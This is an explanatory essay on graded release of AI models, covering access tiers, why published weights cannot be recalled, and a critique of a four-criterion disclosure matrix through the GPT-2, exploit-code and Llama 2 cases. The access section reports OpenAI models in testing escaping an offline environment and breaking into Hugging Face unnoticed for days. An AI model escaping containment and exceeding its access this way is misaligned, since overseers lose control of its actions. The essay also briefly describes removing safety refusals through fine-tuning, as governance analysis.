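# Decision matrices for AI model disclosure: rating severity, exploitability, mitigation and the public benefit of openness

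## Ways of releasing a model, and which can be reversed

A disclosure decision matrix is a table that helps a developer or review board decide how widely to release an AI model. Its users rate the model as low, medium or high on four criteria: how much harm misuse would do, how easy misuse is, what defences exist, and what the public gains from openness. The table then maps those ratings to a recommendation of full release, staged or controlled release, or delay. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but full release is permanent because the company cannot take back copies that other people have already made.

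### What a developer releases

Most disputes about releasing a model are about its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers by running the model on a huge number of examples and adjusting them along the way, and the finished weights are stored as a set of files. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that architecture and training data also affect performance, but the weights are what a person needs to run the finished model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

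Fine-tuning trains a finished model on additional data to adapt it to a task or change how it behaves. It needs far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a fraudster can adapt the same model to write scam letters.

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, cites researchers who did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that by July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was hosting more than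 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

Refusals matter because much of what a strong model can do is dual-use, meaning it serves harmful ends as well as good ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make these models commercially and scientifically valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them.

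### Seven forms of access

Developers can release a model in several ways between fully open and fully closed. For a release decision, the useful distinction is what the developer can still do afterwards. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Form of access | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change | What the developer can withdraw |
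|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if staff are watching | Everything | Everything |
| Selected partners | Use by known organisations | Model and safeguards, for all partners at once | Any partner's access |
| Public API | Requests and outputs, account by account | Model, filters and rate limits, for all users at once | One account or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the training data that customers upload | The same, though each customised version needs its own checks | Customised versions too |
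| Gated download | Who applied for a copy | Future versions only | Permission for new downloads |
| Open weights | Download counts, at most | Future versions only | The official listing |
| Fully open release | Download counts, at most | Future versions only | The official listing |

In principle, a developer has the most control over a model it uses only internally, but its actual control depends on how well it monitors the model. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown exploit to break into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for several days. An unreleased model can also get out through theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, public case was known as of December 2025, but cites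 research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Giving access only to selected partners lets outsiders use a model while the developer still knows who they are. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer cannot fully tell whether approved users are sharing their credentials or screens. The developer can still cut off anyone it catches doing this.

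With a public API, most users are strangers to the host, but the model stays on the host's servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The last of these was tested on 12 June 2026, when a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, says the company had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. The models had launched three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). Nobody disputed that Anthropic could carry out the order, though the company disputed the reasons for it.

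Withdrawing a hosted model ends only future use. Users keep any text or code they have already obtained from it, including anything they got by jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past the model's safeguards.

A hosted fine-tuning service falls between ordinary hosted access and releasing the weights. Customers upload data, and the developer trains a customised version that stays on its own servers. NTIA notes that people can use such services to get around a closed model's safeguards, so customers can do some of what they could do with the weights themselves. *Staged release*, an online post about what AI companies should do before a wide launch, tentatively suggests leaving fine-tuning out at first for this reason. The developer can still inspect the uploaded data, test the customised model and delete it.

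Gated download gives the developer little control over access to the model. Applicants identify themselves and accept terms, and the developer then sends them the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and a week later the weights were circulating online. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, but allows that it still puts up a barrier to sharing. If a recipient breaks the terms of use, the developer can complain or perhaps sue, but it has no way to delete copies of the weights.

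Users don't have to apply for access to open weights. Anyone can download the model, alter it, combine it with other models, connect it to tools and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. A licence may forbid some of this, though NTIA warns that such terms can be hard to enforce.

Fully open release adds the training data and the training code. This helps researchers much more, because they can check how the developer built the model and try to reproduce it. It changes little about reversibility, because the developer already could not recall the weights. Sources disagree on the boundary between open weights and fully open release. Solaiman and Brammer both class BLOOM, a multilingual model from a volunteer research group, as fully open, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it a step lower because its licence restricts use.

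### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer cannot remotely shut down copies of a released model file, because they are exact, run on the holder's own machine or a rented one, and never need to contact the developer. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that works without any central party, so there was no single host that could be asked to remove it.

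Open-weight models are also harder to repair. When a developer fixes a flaw in a hosted model, every user gets the fix. After an open-weight release, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Some will not bother, and anyone who depends on the flaw will deliberately keep the old version.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework is a joint product of the safety group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so this view is not confined to closed laboratories. Waiting also has value in itself, because it keeps both options available.

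Some obstacles to running a model remain after its weights are published. The developer does not set these obstacles and cannot increase them later, though they are easy to mistake for control. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Large models also tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal takedown requests. But users can rent chips by the hour, compression techniques reduce the hardware a model needs, and small versions of some strong models run on a personal computer.

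Zhang considers a release irreversible once the weights are publicly available. Brammer writes that developers "can lose control" of downloads, but uses "impossible" only for walking back a fully open release. The LLaMA leak suggests drawing the line earlier than either does, at the first copy that leaves the developer's servers for a machine the developer cannot inspect. On that view, gated download belongs in the same category as open weights, even if users must apply for access.

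### Where the idea of grading disclosure comes from

The vocabulary comes from computer security. A person who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which alerts both users and attackers, or say nothing, which leaves the flaw in place. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers who study attacks on language models to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication.

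OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it called the staged release of its language model GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). The analogy is loose. In software, the waiting period ends with a patch, and once users have installed it, the published flaw is much less useful to an attacker. Many misuses of a model have no patch and no company responsible for writing one. For example, nobody can ship an update that protects readers from fake news articles. Releasing weights also gives people a working tool, whereas a vulnerability report describes a weakness. And if the flaw is in an open-weight model, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* can recommend only best-effort attempts to alert the developer or the platforms hosting it.

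The main idea AI developers took from security, then, was that disclosure comes in degrees. In February 2023, Solaiman applied this idea to models with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is an odd entry, since it means moving through the other levels over time. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control. Solaiman describes the options and the considerations on each side, and leaves the choice to whoever is releasing the model.

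In December 2023 Brammer turned a gradient of this kind into a table for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute had spent six months surveying and interviewing people from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and running a working group. The table rates six types of risk at each of seven levels of access, on a five-step scale from relatively low to relatively high.

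| Type of risk | Fully closed | Paper only | Query API | Modular API | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | low | medium | low | medium | medium-high | high | high |
| Malicious use | low | low | low-medium | medium | medium-high | medium-high | high |
| Capability overhang | low | low-medium | low | low | medium-high | medium-high | high |
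| Compliance failure | low | low | low | low | medium | medium-high | high |
| Human out of the loop | low | low | low | low | medium | medium-high | high |
| Reinforcing bias | medium-high | low | high | medium-high | medium | medium | medium |

A modular API shows users more of a model's workings than a query API, which returns only outputs. In a race to the bottom, companies cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors. Capability overhang means abilities the developers did not foresee, and compliance failure means rules that nobody can enforce any longer.

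The ratings rise towards the open end in every row but one of the six. The exception is bias, which Brammer rates worst for a query API because a hosted chatbot can spread its biases to millions of people who cannot inspect it. The report acknowledges that the evidence behind the ratings is uneven. No study had documented a model taking the human out of the loop, so that whole row is the working group's best estimate. The ratings for capability overhang also rely on the group's consensus.

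The table would be a poor guide to releasing a particular model. Each cell rates a level of access for powerful models in general, so a mediocre chatbot and a model that could help to build a weapon would get the same ratings. Brammer discusses the benefits of openness in the text but deliberately leaves them out of the table, and gives no rule for combining the six ratings into one. Almost any such rule would assign the lowest total risk to the most closed options, so a developer who followed it would never go beyond publishing a paper.

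A disclosure decision matrix uses ratings of a particular model, including its benefits, to determine the level of access. Some later proposals work the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie tiers of open-weight release to demonstrated safety and the context of the risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts systems into tiers and rules out open weights for the third tier.

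## The four-criterion disclosure decision matrix

Malik and ul Haq, who both come from the telecommunications industry, proposed the four-criterion matrix in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). They complain that AI developers decide about release mostly in private and case by case, with no shared criteria for when to publish, restrict or wait. Unlike Brammer's table, their matrix ends with a row that gives the recommended action.

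| Criterion | "Low" column | "Medium" column | "High" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk severity | Misuse would cause minor harm or inconvenience | Misuse could hurt particular targets, for example through financial fraud | Misuse could do widespread or catastrophic harm, such as a large cyberattack or help with bioterrorism |
| Exploitability | Misuse takes expert skill or a lot of resources | Misuse takes some expertise or access | Anyone could misuse it by copying and pasting |
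| Mitigation availability | Defences exist and are ready to deploy | Defences are still in development | Nobody knows of a defence |
| Public benefit of openness | High: reproducible research, security work or public trust depends on it | Moderate: some benefit, but no urgency | Low: little interest beyond curiosity |
| Recommended action | Full release | Staged release or controlled access, such as an API, an embargo or safety monitoring | Delay or restriction until defences exist and the risk has fallen |

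The column headings are misleading for two rows, mitigation availability and public benefit. The columns run from least to most worrying, so strong defences and high public benefit both sit under "low". A harmless model with strong defences and great value to researchers belongs in the full-release column on all four criteria. But its mitigation availability and public benefit are high in the ordinary sense, so a reader who takes the headings literally would put those two ratings in the delay column.

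Malik and ul Haq rate mitigation availability for GPT-2 as "low" because few tools for detecting its output existed, but in their own matrix "low" means that defences are ready to deploy. Their caption also describes mitigation as running from immature to mature, the opposite of the order in the row. Headings such as "favours full release", "favours staging" and "favours delay" would fix the problem without changing anything else.

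### The ethical argument for proportional disclosure

The matrix is supposed to rest on moral theory as well as risk assessment. Malik and ul Haq begin with utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, and offer a formula:

Expected harm = probability of misuse × severity of consequences × population exposed

Under this formula, a remote risk can justify strict controls. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming 10 million people has the same expected harm as a certainty of harming 10,000 people equally badly. Secrecy can also raise expected harm if it keeps researchers from building defences. So the best time to release depends on how good the defences are.

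Under deontological ethics, some actions are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. Here the authors start from a duty to disclose, because other people have a right to pursue science and to benefit from technical progress. A stronger duty, such as protecting innocent life, can override it for a time, but a developer's wish to stay ahead of its competitors can't. Virtue ethics judges actions by what a person of good character would do, and the authors conclude that a prudent and responsible laboratory would weigh the risks first and explain its reasons even when it withholds a model.

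Malik and ul Haq conclude that all three theories support proportional disclosure, meaning that restrictions should grow with the danger and loosen as defences mature. This is plausible, but it leaves more undecided than they suggest. They compare the theories side by side in only one situation, high risk with weak defences, where almost anyone would advise caution. Even there, the theories lead to different decisions. The utilitarian delays or restricts disclosure, the deontologist discloses to a vetted or limited audience, and the virtue ethicist prefers a cautious staged release.

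The theories could also conflict outright. Suppose releasing a model would probably save many more lives than it took, but would foreseeably help someone kill a few people. The expected-harm calculation favours release, but a strict duty not to contribute to killing might forbid it. A committee that agrees disclosure should come in degrees would still have to decide which degree is right.

### The decision tree and the shorter table

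The paper makes its argument usable by turning it into a three-step decision tree. The developer first checks whether the model can produce dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a bioweapon, targeted disinformation, or exploits for zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). It then works out how easily a malicious person could use these outputs, given the skill, money and access required. Finally, it checks whether filters, detection tools or legal controls exist or could be introduced with the release.

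The tree's steps do not include public benefit. Malik and ul Haq also leave it out when they first state the principle, which bases disclosure on severity, ease of exploitation and available defences. Only the matrix treats benefit as a separate criterion. A team that followed the tree could therefore restrict a moderately risky model without considering what researchers would lose.

A shorter table bases the release decision on risk level and the maturity of defences. Harmless tools and benchmarking software have proven defences and get full release. Coding assistants and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks) have partial defences and get staged or API-only release. Models that can generate exploits or disinformation have weak or untested defences and are delayed or restricted.

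This table has three levels of risk and three levels of defence, which make nine possible pairings, but it covers only the three in which defences weaken as risk rises. It has no entry for a dangerous model with proven defences. It also omits fairly harmless models whose misuse nobody has worked out how to stop, although a lot of ordinary software fits that description.

### Three worked cases with the same answer

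Malik and ul Haq apply the matrix to GPT-2, to models that write exploit code, and to Meta's Llama 2. They use rating words in their everyday sense, so "low" mitigation availability means poor defences.

| Case | Severity | Exploitability | Mitigation availability | Public benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Staged release |
| Models that write exploit code | High | High | Medium | Medium | Controlled access |
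| Llama 2 | Medium to high | High | Medium | High | Staged or gated release |

All three examples fall in the middle column. None of them is a model safe enough to release fully or dangerous enough to hold back, so they can't show that the matrix can distinguish between models. A rule of "always stage the release" would have produced the same three results. The authors also chose the ratings themselves, years after the GPT-2 and Llama 2 decisions, when they knew what had happened.

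It isn't clear how Malik and ul Haq got from the ratings to the recommendations. Four criteria with three levels each allow 81 combinations. In three of these, all the ratings fall in the same column, and the bottom row gives the action. For the other 78, they write that the combination determines the recommendation, but they give no rule for combining the ratings. All of their own cases are among these 78. GPT-2 and the exploit-writing model each have two ratings in the staging column and two in the delay column. Llama 2's high public benefit falls in the full-release column, while its high exploitability falls in the delay column.

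The choice of rule matters because all three models would be delayed if the most worrying rating decided the outcome. The gap also affects low-risk models. A toy model that is harmless, hard to misuse and well defended, but not particularly useful, has three ratings in the full-release column and one in the delay column.

The boundary between staging and delay is also unclear. The paper labels GPT-2's result "staged release" and then says that it fits a temporary restriction until defences improve, which is nearly the wording of the delay column. Exploit generation gets delay or restriction in the shorter table and controlled access in the worked case. Those two verdicts could both be right if the developer delayed the weights and offered an API in the meantime, which is what the paper recommends for that case. But then the matrix would have to give a separate verdict for each form of access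 rather than a single "release" or "delay".

### What happened with GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The company published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

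In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. In August, six months after the announcement, it released a 774-million-parameter version, about half the size of the full model, and said it planned to release the largest "in a few months". The largest came out on 5 November, which Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts as 264 days after the announcement. Malik and ul Haq give the wait as six months, but that was the wait for the 774-million version.

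Malik and ul Haq also misstate why OpenAI released the full model, which is more serious than the error about the date. They say it did so once detection methods had improved and observed misuse had stayed limited. They are right about misuse: OpenAI reported no strong evidence of any, though it said it couldn't know of every threat. But detection was still poor. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of text from the largest model. OpenAI considered this too low to use the detector alone and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

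Much of the case for release was that the largest model added little to what people already had. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI cited, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. Other developers had released larger models since August. By then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy before OpenAI released the original. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) recounts how Gokaslan and Cohen, two students there, also rebuilt the kind of training dataset that OpenAI had withheld. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, also replicated the model but decided not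 to publish it, to support norms of responsible release.

The matrix has no row for any of this. A committee using only the four criteria would have found defences hardly better in November than in February, and so had little reason to change its decision. OpenAI's May 2019 list of considerations did include how likely others were to replicate the model, and when. GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable example of staged release, but weak evidence for using the matrix to decide on it.

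It is hard to establish that the decision to withhold GPT-2 was "ultimately prescient", as Malik and ul Haq call it. Nobody documented serious misuse during the nine months of staging, but this could be because staging prevented it or because the model was never very dangerous. Opinion at the time was divided. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, describes critics who accused OpenAI of fear-mongering for attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of its own text generator, Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument.

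Long delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have not become standard. Commey compares GPT-2 with four later releases. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced, and the weights for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed 11 days after its announcement. He chose these cases to show different release paths, so they don't establish a typical delay. Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release either, and notes that one can end early by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

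### Exploit code and the evidence behind it

For models that write exploit code, Malik and ul Haq rate severity and exploitability as high because an attacker with little skill could run the output. They rate mitigation as medium because patches exist for some known flaws but not for zero-days. Security researchers and penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, would benefit from such a model, but defenders might not keep up after a release. Malik and ul Haq would keep the weights closed and offer monitored API access until there are robust filters and procedures for reporting vulnerabilities.

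Their main evidence that models can do this is hard to trace. They cite a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, "Emergent risks in large language models", both for malware that exploits common vulnerabilities and for step-by-step exploit code. But the identifier they give belongs to a different paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). That paper argues that when abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, the cause is often the researcher's choice of metric. All-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look abrupt, while smoother measures show gradual change. The paper does not support the claim about exploit code.

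Other details suggest that the paper needed more careful editing. The authors say their Llama 2 table shows an experimental set-up and success rates for adversarial prompts, but it contains only the four ratings. Its heading dates those ratings to 2019, four years before Llama 2 existed. The journal accepted the paper twelve days after receiving it.

The claim about exploit code has held up better than its citation. In an abstract published in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Melissa Hathaway writes that frontier models can now find exploitable software flaws on their own, with unprecedented speed and scale. The worked case concerned models that write exploits for known flaws. Once a model can also find unknown ones, existing patches protect much less, and a medium rating for mitigation looks generous.

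### Llama 2 and the limits of gating

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as open weights, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Malik and ul Haq rate its public benefit as high, because outsiders could audit it and more people could do research. They rate its defences as medium, although they acknowledge that users can easily remove them. They suggest that Meta could instead have required researchers to apply for access and tracked their use, or released progressively larger models over time.

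Gated access would probably have achieved little, given how quickly the first LLaMA model leaked, and Meta could not have reliably tracked use on other people's machines. Of the options listed, releasing the models in stages by size is more practical, since a developer can keep a larger model on its own servers until it has seen how people use a smaller one.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked time to red-team it sufficiently, which means having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The delay did little to protect against misuse, since the stronger 70-billion-parameter version was already public, but it makes sense as a rule that developers shouldn't release what they haven't tested. The matrix has no place for such a rule, because its users have to rate every criterion low, medium or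 high and can't record that testing is unfinished.

### The authors' case for the matrix

Malik and ul Haq claim that their tool's clear criteria make release decisions look less arbitrary or political. They also claim that an organisation can use the tool to compare its decisions across generations of models, give outsiders a principled justification, and recalibrate the ratings as technology changes.

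The benefit to outsiders seems the most convincing. Crootof had warned that a company could exaggerate a model's danger to justify keeping it closed for selfish reasons. If the company has to publish its four ratings, critics can at least dispute a specific one. The claimed benefit of consistency is less convincing because, without a rule for combining the ratings, two committees could agree on all four and still reach opposite decisions.

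The matrix is also much simpler than earlier proposals. Crootof listed ten factors for deciding whether to publish AI research. Four correspond roughly to the matrix: the magnitude of harm, its likelihood (including the resources an attacker needs), the possible responses, and the benefits lost by not publishing. The others include who would be hurt, whether accidents as well as deliberate misuse could cause the harm, how soon it might happen, whether it would be permanent, and whether victims could trace it and obtain redress. A committee can fill in four ratings in an afternoon, which is easier than answering ten open questions. But the matrix can give the same ratings to a model whose harm is temporary and one whose harm is permanent.

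Malik and ul Haq call their matrix a guide for structuring deliberation and accept that it leaves room for judgement. Severity is often uncertain, especially for new capabilities with little record of real misuse. Users may underestimate a risk and release something dangerous, or overestimate it and hold back something useful. To address this, Malik and ul Haq propose a committee of ethicists, security professionals and other specialists. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) similarly suggests that such a board could oversee individual releases.

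They also want committees to revisit decisions periodically, and give the example of a model that seems high-risk at launch and becomes safer to release as defences improve. That works if the developer has kept the model on its own servers. If the committee published the weights and later finds that it rated severity too low, it can correct the rating but can't undo the release.

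## Risk severity

Severity is how much harm a misuse would do if it succeeded. A committee rating it should set aside how likely anyone is to try and how likely they are to succeed. A model that could help someone start a pandemic should still be rated high in severity even if almost every attempt would fail.

"Succeeded" has to mean that someone completed the harmful act, and Malik and ul Haq are unclear about this. Their examples of high severity are a large cyberattack and "bioterrorism guidance", but guidance hurts nobody until a person acts on it. Malik and ul Haq acknowledge elsewhere that many dangerous outputs still take expertise to use.

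### Severity, likelihood and capability

Much of the reasoning behind the paper's severity ratings is about capability, meaning what a model can do. Malik and ul Haq rate GPT-2 as medium because it could write coherent fake news and spam, but they don't estimate how the fake articles would affect people.

A more capable model can make harm more likely without making the worst outcome worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, has two thresholds for biological and chemical capability. At "High", a model can help a novice make a known weapon. OpenAI expects this to make terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent, but with the same kinds of weapon as before. At "Critical", a model can help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human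 help. This threshold concerns severity as well as likelihood, because OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create such new agents could cause millions of deaths.

The form of release can also change severity. If a fraudster uses a hosted model, the developer can close the account after the first thousand victims, but it can't cut off someone running downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues want more cautious capability triggers for open-weight models because misuse is more likely to go unchecked. The same reasoning applies to severity, since a campaign that nobody can interrupt may do more damage.

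### Counting the victims twice

Malik and ul Haq's expected-harm formula multiplies probability, severity and the population exposed. This works if severity means the harm to each person. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fraud campaign takes $500 from each of 2 million people:

0.1 × $500 × 2,000,000 = $100 million

But in the matrix, "high" severity already means widespread harm, so the rating includes the number of victims. Anyone who takes severity in that sense and multiplies it by the population counts the victims twice. The campaign's total damage is $1 billion, so the calculation becomes:

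0.1 × $1 billion × 2,000,000 = $200 trillion

That is more than the world economy produces in a year, so the figure is clearly implausible, but the same mistake is easy to miss when a committee multiplies scores out of three.

Counting victims twice can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a cyberattack is as likely as the fraud and costs 100 companies $20 million each. The attack does $2 billion of damage, twice as much as the fraud, but counting victims twice makes the fraud look 10,000 times worse than the attack.

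A formula that fits the matrix has only two terms:

Expected harm = probability that misuse succeeds × total harm if it succeeds

The word "exposed" is awkward in a severity rating. A scam email can reach 10 million people, but only a few thousand of them may lose money. In an epidemic, the number of people exposed is part of the outcome, so a committee can't know it in advance.

A single probability is a poor measure of risk for crimes that happen constantly. Someone will almost certainly use a popular model for fraud, so it is more useful to estimate the number of frauds per year and the average loss from each.

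### Two million frauds or one attack

The matrix lists financial fraud as an example of medium severity and a large cyberattack as an example of high severity. A committee following these examples would rate the two differently even when the losses are equal. Two million frauds of $500 each cost $1 billion, as much as one very large cyberattack.

Many small frauds and one large attack may cost the same in dollars but do different amounts of harm, and either could be worse. Losing $500 can leave a poor household unable to pay rent, whereas a large company may be insured. But a single attack might shut down hospitals or payment systems and do damage that isn't counted in its dollar cost. Neither argument justifies rating the frauds lower just because each one is small.

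The severity rating depends on what the committee counts as one misuse. A single $500 fraud is arguably low severity. All the fraud in a year might be high severity, but that total depends on how many people try, so the rating would partly measure likelihood. The best compromise is probably to rate what one person or group could do in one campaign. If a single gang could use the model to defraud 2 million people, severity is high. If thousands of fraudsters would each take a few thousand dollars, severity is lower, and the exploitability rating should reflect how many people could commit such fraud. The drawback is that the total loss from many small frauds then appears only when the committee combines the two ratings.

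### Typical, reasonable worst or worst possible

Even one kind of misuse can have outcomes that range in severity. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average loss is about $101 million, so a committee that rated severity by the typical attack would ignore nearly all of the expected damage.

Rating severity by the worst possible outcome would give nearly every model a high rating, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any general-purpose model to a catastrophe.

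The remaining option is to rate the reasonable worst case, the worst outcome for which the committee can describe a credible sequence of steps. OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which dangers to track, requiring an identifiable causal pathway from the model to severe harm. But a developer in a hurry can dismiss a pandemic as far-fetched, and no committee can describe a scenario it hasn't thought of. If the committee writes the scenario next to the rating, outsiders at least have something specific to dispute.

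Malik and ul Haq don't say which outcome they are rating, and it seems to vary from case to case. They rate GPT-2 by fairly ordinary misuse, such as spam, but rate exploit-writing models by the large attacks they "could" enable. They rate Llama 2 "medium to high", which isn't one of the matrix's three levels. This rating could be a sensible way to record the gap between the model's typical and worst misuse, for which the matrix has no column.

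### Where developers draw the line

The leading developers publish their own rules for severe risks. Anthropic has its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta has its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI now has two sets of rules, because it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

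| Framework | Current version | What it treats as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Governance | May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
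| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | "Severe harm", which it links to critical capability levels |
| Meta | April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control |

OpenAI's two figures are so far apart that an incident that killed 500 people would be well above the threshold in one document and below it in the other. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safeguards deal with smaller harms.

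The lower figure closely follows Californian law. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's AI transparency bill, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier Assembly analysis gives 100 people instead of 50. There was no scientific reason to choose exactly 50 or 100. The words "single incident" would probably exclude 2 million separate frauds, no matter how much money the victims lost.

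Anthropic deliberately avoids the statutory definition and deals with legal thresholds in separate documents. Its policy sets no general figure for deaths or dollars, but its benchmark for new chemical and biological weapons is events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A definition in words can include harms that a death toll would miss, such as the collapse of a government, but it gives outsiders less to check and a company more room to decide that a particular danger doesn't qualify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, similarly faults DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

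These frameworks use severity differently from the matrix. The developer decides in advance which outcomes would be severe and which capabilities could lead to them, then tests each new model for those capabilities. Tse and colleagues similarly separate unacceptable outcomes ("red lines") from early warning signs ("yellow lines"). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that twelve developers had published such policies and that capability thresholds were common among them.

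Deciding in advance which categories of harm count as severe is more consistent than asking a committee to estimate severity again for every model, and the decision is harder to weaken when a launch date is close. However, harms outside the chosen categories, such as ordinary fraud, may get little attention, whereas a matrix can at least rate them.

### The top level has no ceiling

The matrix's high level starts at widespread harm and has no upper limit. It includes both a cyberattack that costs companies a few billion dollars but kills nobody and a pandemic that kills millions. Even among outcomes that kill people, one could kill 50 and another 5 million, which is 100,000 times as many. Two models rated "high" could therefore differ more in severity than a "low" model and a "high" one.

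A wide "high" category is a problem because a high rating doesn't automatically lead to delay. The matrix also covers defences and public benefit, and a committee might reasonably decide that great benefits justify some risk of a costly attack from which companies can recover. Only extraordinary benefits would justify a similar risk of a pandemic. If both risks are rated "high", the committee can't record why it would treat them differently. Wide categories also cause numerical errors when someone turns the ratings into scores.

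One remedy is to divide the top level using lines that already exist:

- **Major:** more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- **Mass:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Global:** consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

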